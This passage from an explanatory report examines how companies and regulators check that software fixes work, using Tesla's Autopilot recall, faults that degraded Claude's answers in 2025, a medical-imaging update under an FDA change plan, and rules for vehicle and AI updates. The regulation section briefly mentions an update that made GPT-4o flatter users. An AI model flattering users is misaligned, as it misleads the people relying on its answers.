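The number 0.00008 is the difference between the two rates. Each bus that a car waits for raises L very slightly, and each failure divides it by five. The company concludes that the fix worked if L reaches 19 and that it did nothing if L falls to 1/19. With these limits, the chance of either mistake is about 5%, however often the team checks L. The table gives the rule for a fleet that meets 3,000 stopped buses a school day.

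| Failures so far | Conclude the fix did nothing if they all happen by | Conclude the fix worked if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Day 13 |
| 1 | | Day 19 |
| 2 | Day 1 | Day 26 |
| 3 | Day 7 | Day 33 |
| 4 | Day 14 | Day 40 |

The test only compares the two rates. If the true rate is 1 in 25,000, the result may support either one, so the company should set the lower rate at a level it would accept.

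The company should also write down beforehand what counts as a failure and what it will do in each case. Otherwise, when a third failure would end the test, someone can attribute it to a remote agent's wrong answer and leave it out. Excluding such failures may be fair, but only if the company chose that rule before the test.

### Crashes after Tesla's Autopilot remedy

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for about two million cars. The five-part software remedy included larger inattention warnings on some models and stricter checks on drivers just after they turned Autopilot on and near traffic lights and signs off the highway. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for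 drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA then closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ24009, announcing it in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) on 25 April 2024. By then it knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the remedy. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts them into 9 in which the car hit something in its path, 6 in which it lost grip on a slippery road, and 5 in which the driver had accidentally turned off the steering function while the cruise control stayed on.

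Twenty crashes in about four months show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of these kinds, but not whether it prevented any, because NHTSA did not know how far the cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla in its letter for weekly mileage on Autopilot with the remedy, on Autopilot without it, and with Autopilot off. Those figures would allow a comparison within the same weeks, though an imperfect one, since owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't.

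Some of the agency's evidence did not depend on mileage. When its test centre blocked the camera that watches the driver, it found no difference in when the old and new software began their warnings. The fifth part of the remedy added a setting that lets drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull of a lever. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows down and the driver notices. But the setting was off by default in cars already on the road when they received the remedy, and owners could switch it on or off even while driving. Five of the 20 crashes were of the kind this setting should help with, so it matters whether those drivers had turned it on. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis had gone into showing that the changes would improve safety.

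Tesla had also changed one part of the remedy after releasing it, and had sent out other updates aimed at reducing crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. If crashes fell, NHTSA would have to work out which change was responsible. It asked Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each of the other updates, figures that every company should be able to give for its own fixes.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts installations, so a car counts as remedied whether its single-pull setting is on or off.

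NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings from the query. It gave Tesla more time to provide some answers in late August 2024 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024), and by December 2026 the query had apparently been open for more than two and a half years. Money Talks News left the query out of its April 2026 list of open Tesla investigations, but it also left out the phantom-braking investigation, which was open until June.

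### Three faults in Claude

A failure is harder to count when each instance looks like an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic took weeks to find the three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model were misrouted to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. A user who had reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

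On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.

A fix exposed the remaining fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, so it added a workaround. The following August, its engineers corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes return completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on unrelated things, such as whether debugging tools were running.

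Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and sent the change to a small group first. None of this caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of a set of questions right, but only 60% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by only 0.24 points, and a team would need about 250,000 questions before the change and as many after it to detect the drop reliably. With 16% misrouted, the average falls by 4.8 points, and about 740 questions each time would be enough. Counting Thai characters in English answers is far more sensitive, because the normal count is close to zero.

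Users began complaining in early August, before the tests detected the faults, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, as reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and the company did not immediately connect the increase to that day's change. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to describe a vague general decline. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback.

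Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, since a test on a separate server can't detect misrouted traffic. It added a check for unexpected characters and planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

Anthropic's evidence that its fixes had worked varied between the faults. It could check directly whether requests were going to the right servers. For the bug in how models chose words, it confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. Users' reports then led it to undo the change on Opus 3 eight days later. It also undid the change on Sonnet 4, but it could not reproduce the bug there, so it had no failing case to confirm that fix. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described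 the problems as under control on 12 September and resolved on 17 September. Five days without visible problems would be weak evidence on their own, since the first fault had gone unidentified for more than three weeks.

In the Claude Code episode of spring 2026, too, only a broader set of tests revealed a loss of quality.

### When people act on the model's output

When doctors act on a medical model's predictions, they can change the outcomes used to check those predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to return to intensive care, and 40 of them would return if nobody did anything. Doctors give all 100 extra attention and prevent half of the returns. The records show 20 returns instead of 40, so the model appears to be right half as often, although its predictions are just as good. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version could learn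 that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

Doctors can review the predictions instead of waiting for outcomes. The RiskBlend paper gives a figure of 10 to 15 minutes per review, so a doctor who spends an hour a day on it can check only about 150 predictions a month. If an update raised the error rate from 10% to 15%, the hospital would need about 680 reviewed predictions from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Reviewing that many from the updated version would take four and a half months, and the worse model would be in use the whole time. A hospital can get an answer sooner by running both versions on the same patients and reviewing only the predictions that differ.

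### Who can check that a fix worked

The company usually holds the data on failures, exposure and which version was running, and outsiders see very little of it. Tesla sent its first answers about the Autopilot remedy on 1 July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep all of them confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) explains that there is therefore no public version. The same happened a year later in the investigation of poor visibility, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

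Ordinary carmakers' data can be just as hard to see. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a query into Ford pickups whose rear-view camera images still froze after a software fix. It said owners had made five complaints, but withheld the number of failures Ford had reported. It also withheld the total for Waymo's school-bus incidents.

Even the regulator may lack the facts needed to tell whether a fix worked. Tesla began developing an update to its visibility detection in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not have compared crash rates for cars with and without the update.

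Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A trip log can show where someone lives, and a chatbot conversation can reveal even more. A bare count of failures can also mislead the public, as the 12 and 15 in the earlier example would. But weekly totals raise fewer of these problems than full logs do. Waymo could publish the number of stopped buses its cars met each week, the number they passed and the software version, without identifying any passengers. Competitors might learn something about its business, but that seems a minor drawback when the company is asking the public to believe that a danger to children has gone.

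Outsiders can also collect their own data, for example by sending a chatbot the same questions every day and checking whether the answers get worse. This would reveal a large drop but would probably miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. It would also miss a larger fault if all of the tester's requests went to the same healthy server. Austin's bus cameras are a better source because they record the outcome without relying on Waymo's software, but they cover only one city, and the district does not know how many buses Waymo's cars waited for.

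Comparing two incomplete counts can give a better estimate of the total than either count alone. Suppose the company's monitoring finds 12 passes in a city, the bus cameras find 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The company found 8 of the cameras' 10, so it probably finds about 80% of all passes, which puts the true total at about 15. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest. The company and the school district would have to compare their lists event by event, but they could do so confidentially and publish only the estimate. The method also assumes that the two counts miss different events. If the company's software and the bus cameras both do badly in the dark, the real total will be higher than 15.

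## What law and safety standards require of an update

A regulator can examine an update before it reaches the fleet, check how it performs afterwards, or do both. US vehicle law relies mostly on checking afterwards, while US medical-device law and European vehicle law put more weight on examining the update beforehand. Most of these rules require a company to keep the remaining risk acceptable but do not specify how many tests that takes. Hardly any require it to show that a failure can never recur.

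### US vehicles

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale or updates before release. But if a maker decides that its vehicles have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect free of charge. The notice is called a Part 573 report, after the federal regulation that governs it.

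The report has to give the number of vehicles, the estimated share with the defect, a description of the defect, the events that led to the maker's decision, and the plan for a remedy. If a vehicle does not meet a specific federal standard, the maker also has to supply the test results that showed this. The maker does not have to supply any tests of the remedy. Waymo therefore met the reporting requirement when it wrote only "successful validation" about the testing of its school-bus update.

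Even a statement of what an update is intended to do may satisfy NHTSA. In May 2026, NHTSA ordered Waymo to amend its report on the flooded-road recall because Waymo had not described a final remedy. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter sent five weeks later, contains no such order, although the construction-zone remedy was also still in development. The difference seems to be that Waymo had said the new software would detect construction zones and avoid entering them.

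An engineer can learn most of what she needs to know about a replaced bracket from a description of the new part, but she learns very little from a description of retrained software unless it includes the number of tests, how the company chose them and what counted as a pass. In 2018 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA's monitoring of recalls did not ensure that manufacturers reported their remedies completely and on time.

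After a recall, the maker files eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, each counting the vehicles that have received the remedy. Since Waymo updates its own fleet, its count can reach 100% before the first report is due. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* lists comparing how often a defect occurs in different groups of vehicles among the purposes of the reporting rules. The routine reports can't support that comparison because they include neither failures nor exposure.

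NHTSA can reopen the matter with a recall query, as it did over Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's handling of school buses. Federal law also lets any interested person, which could include a school district, apply for a hearing on whether a maker has met its duty to remedy a defect. If NHTSA decides the maker hasn't, the agency must order further action.

As written, US vehicle safety law requires the maker to remedy a defect, not just make it rarer. In practice, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) weighs the risk, as it did when it closed its investigation of Tesla's phantom braking.

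### Recalls for software that keeps changing

In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating crashes into emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot recognise their flashing lights. Tesla had not filed a recall. The agency wrote to ask why, and said a company must file one whenever an update addresses a safety defect, however the update reaches the car. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later objected to calling an over-the-air update a "recall".

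He has a point about the word "recall". It suggests a trip to a garage, and a company that promptly files recalls for small faults can look more dangerous than one that rarely files any. But the filing matters more than its name because it creates a public record. Most of what outsiders know about how Waymo's August 2025 release caused cars to pass school buses comes from the recall report. If Waymo had put the fix into its next release without filing a recall, Austin's school district would have had its videos but no published explanation of the fault to compare them with.

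The five-day deadline suits software badly because it runs from the maker's decision that a defect exists, and the maker can release a software fix before making that decision. Waymo's board decided on the school-bus recall 33 days after its safety committee approved the hotfix, and by then every car had the new software. NHTSA can penalise a company that should have decided sooner, but it had no say in whether the hotfix was good enough to release.

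Recall law also treats a remedy as permanent, like a new bracket on a car, but the next software release may replace the repaired version within weeks. Part 573 does not require the maker to rerun its tests on later releases. Waymo's recall reports, for example, do not show whether a later release weakened its June freeway remedy. NHTSA could require makers to name the tests they used for each remedy and report the results for every new version during the years of follow-up.

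### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. The maker can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

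The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the maker intends.
2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

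The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance explains which changes may qualify. A maker might retrain a model to improve its accuracy, accept images from new scanners, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

Two of the testing recommendations address problems that affect any regression suite. Test data should be separate from the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from different sites. The maker should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If a plan let each version be two points less accurate than the last, five updates could all pass and leave the device ten points less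 accurate than the one the FDA authorised.

If a change fails to meet its pass criteria, the maker must record the failure and hold the change back. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when, for example, someone has mislabelled the test scans, but it also lets a maker explain away an unwelcome result.

These plans suit expected improvements better than unexpected faults. A plan for retraining on new scans could cover the repair of many recognition errors, but other faults may need a change the plan doesn't mention. Even then, for many devices, the FDA doesn't require a new application if the software change only returns the device to its authorised specification.

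### An update made under an FDA plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. On 7 November 2025, the FDA cleared a change plan for the software (FDA, 2025). The plan lets Fibresolve's maker, Imvaria, change the model's architecture, add training data and use extra inputs alongside the scan, as long as statistical tests chosen in advance show that performance is no worse.

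The second version adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required Imvaria to show that any loss was smaller than 10 percentage points.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
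|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed easily, since both intervals exclude a loss of 10 points. That margin is generous, because a version that flagged 31% of patients with the disease instead of 41% would find about a quarter fewer of them.

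The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that version 2 is better. The paper's McNemar test found no difference, but it compared how many patients each version flagged as having the disease (63 for both), not how many each version got right.

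Imvaria had also used these 300 patients to obtain the original authorisation. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions fair, and Imvaria trained neither version on them. But if Imvaria chooses every later version by its results on the same patients, it risks overfitting to them. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* warned that the results might not hold for newer equipment. The agency therefore required Imvaria to collect data after release.

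Such data is important because ordinary incident reports miss slow declines in performance. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture these declines because a gradual loss of performance is not a reportable event.

### UN rules for vehicle software

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, extends this to software updates. An authority first checks the maker's system for managing updates. For each update, the maker must then record its purpose, which functions it may affect, and whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the update may need a new approval before release.

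The maker must also confirm in its records that the update passed verification and validation. This goes further than Part 573, and the authority can ask for the evidence. But the regulation doesn't specify a number of tests or a failure rate, so a maker could satisfy the wording with a statement close to Waymo's "successful validation". A car must also be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an installation fails, but this doesn't help if the update installs correctly and the car then drives badly.

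Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted new rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. A maker will need a safety case and a safety management system, and will have to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the rules require credible testing and monitoring after deployment.

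The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July of draft UN Regulation 185, the version for countries with type approval. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A parallel regulation, the one open to the United States, applies only in countries that write it into their own law. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

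### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Driverless cars mostly fall under vehicle law instead. A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does this check itself.

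The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and documented beforehand are exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail such a definition needs. Both "We will retrain on new data" and a full test protocol might qualify.

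After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents. The Act requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level, which is a lower standard than eliminating a failure.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. This could discourage a company from thoroughly fixing an older system, because the fix might bring the whole system under the Act.

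### General-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude began in August 2025. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and concentrates on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company that signs has to explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If it later changes the model in a way that materially undermines that explanation, it has to redo the risk assessment before releasing the change, but it does not need the office's approval.

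California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must include a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer explains in its own published framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

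Most of the chatbot failures described in earlier sections fall outside these rules. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, probably would not have triggered a new assessment of such risks, and neither would Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code, which left the model's weights unchanged. For everyday failures, companies therefore decide almost entirely for themselves what to test before an update.

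### How the rules compare

| Rules | Before the update | After the update | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | No approval | Report describing the remedy, counts of vehicles updated, possible recall query | Remedy any defect that creates an unreasonable risk |
| FDA change plans | Tests and pass criteria that the FDA authorised in advance | Monitoring by the maker | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
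| UN Regulation 156 | Record of validation, and new approval if approved functions change | Records open to the authority | Vehicle still meets the rules it was approved under |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Safety case | Monitoring by the maker | No unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | New assessment for a substantial modification | Monitoring and incident reports | Acceptable remaining risk |
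| EU code for general-purpose models | New risk assessment if the change undermines the old one | Monitoring and incident reports | Acceptable severe risks |
| California's frontier AI law | Published report for a substantial modification | Incident reports | Thresholds the developer sets |

The FDA plans come closest to specifying how good the evidence must be, because the maker and the agency agree on a numerical standard before the test. NHTSA has the strongest power to act when a remedy fails, but it usually learns of the failure from later incidents.

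### Approval beforehand or correction afterwards

The case against prior approval is that a known fault keeps causing failures while the regulator reviews the fix. According to FDA records, the agency received Fibresolve's change plan on 30 June 2025, and it cleared the plan 130 days later. The original authorisation took more than 18 months, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. Suppose a regulator took 130 days to approve a fix for the invented fleet, whose cars pass three stopped buses each school day. About 90 of those days would be school days, so the cars would pass about 270 more stopped buses before the fix was released.

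*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, similarly argues that reviews will delay improvements to surgical software unless makers have well-designed change plans. Slow approval also tempts companies to save up fixes and submit them together, which makes any new failure harder to trace.

The argument against self-certification is that the maker judges its own fix while the fault is costing it money. Tesla released its Autopilot remedy and Waymo released its school-bus update on their own judgement, and NHTSA later opened a recall query into each.

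A review justifies a longer delay if a useless fix would otherwise stay in place longer. Suppose the failure occurs three times per school day, one fix in five does nothing, and without a review nobody would replace a useless fix for a school year of 180 days. Skipping the review would then lead to an expected 0.2 × 3 × 180 = 108 failures. If the review caught every useless fix and a working one were ready to replace it, it would justify a delay of up to 36 school days. If good monitoring would expose a useless fix within 20 school days, the review would justify a delay of at most four.

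If the cars stay away from the danger during the review, as Waymo's must on California's freeways, the delay costs trips instead of failures.

As a compromise, a vehicle regulator could adapt the FDA's approach and agree with a company in advance how many held-out encounters a school-bus fix must pass, who chooses them, and what the company will publish afterwards. The company could then release a fix on the day it passed. This would not help with a failure that nobody had anticipated, and device makers have been slow to take up the FDA's version. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The researchers could not identify why the others lacked one, and a vehicle regulator would need to find out before copying the idea.
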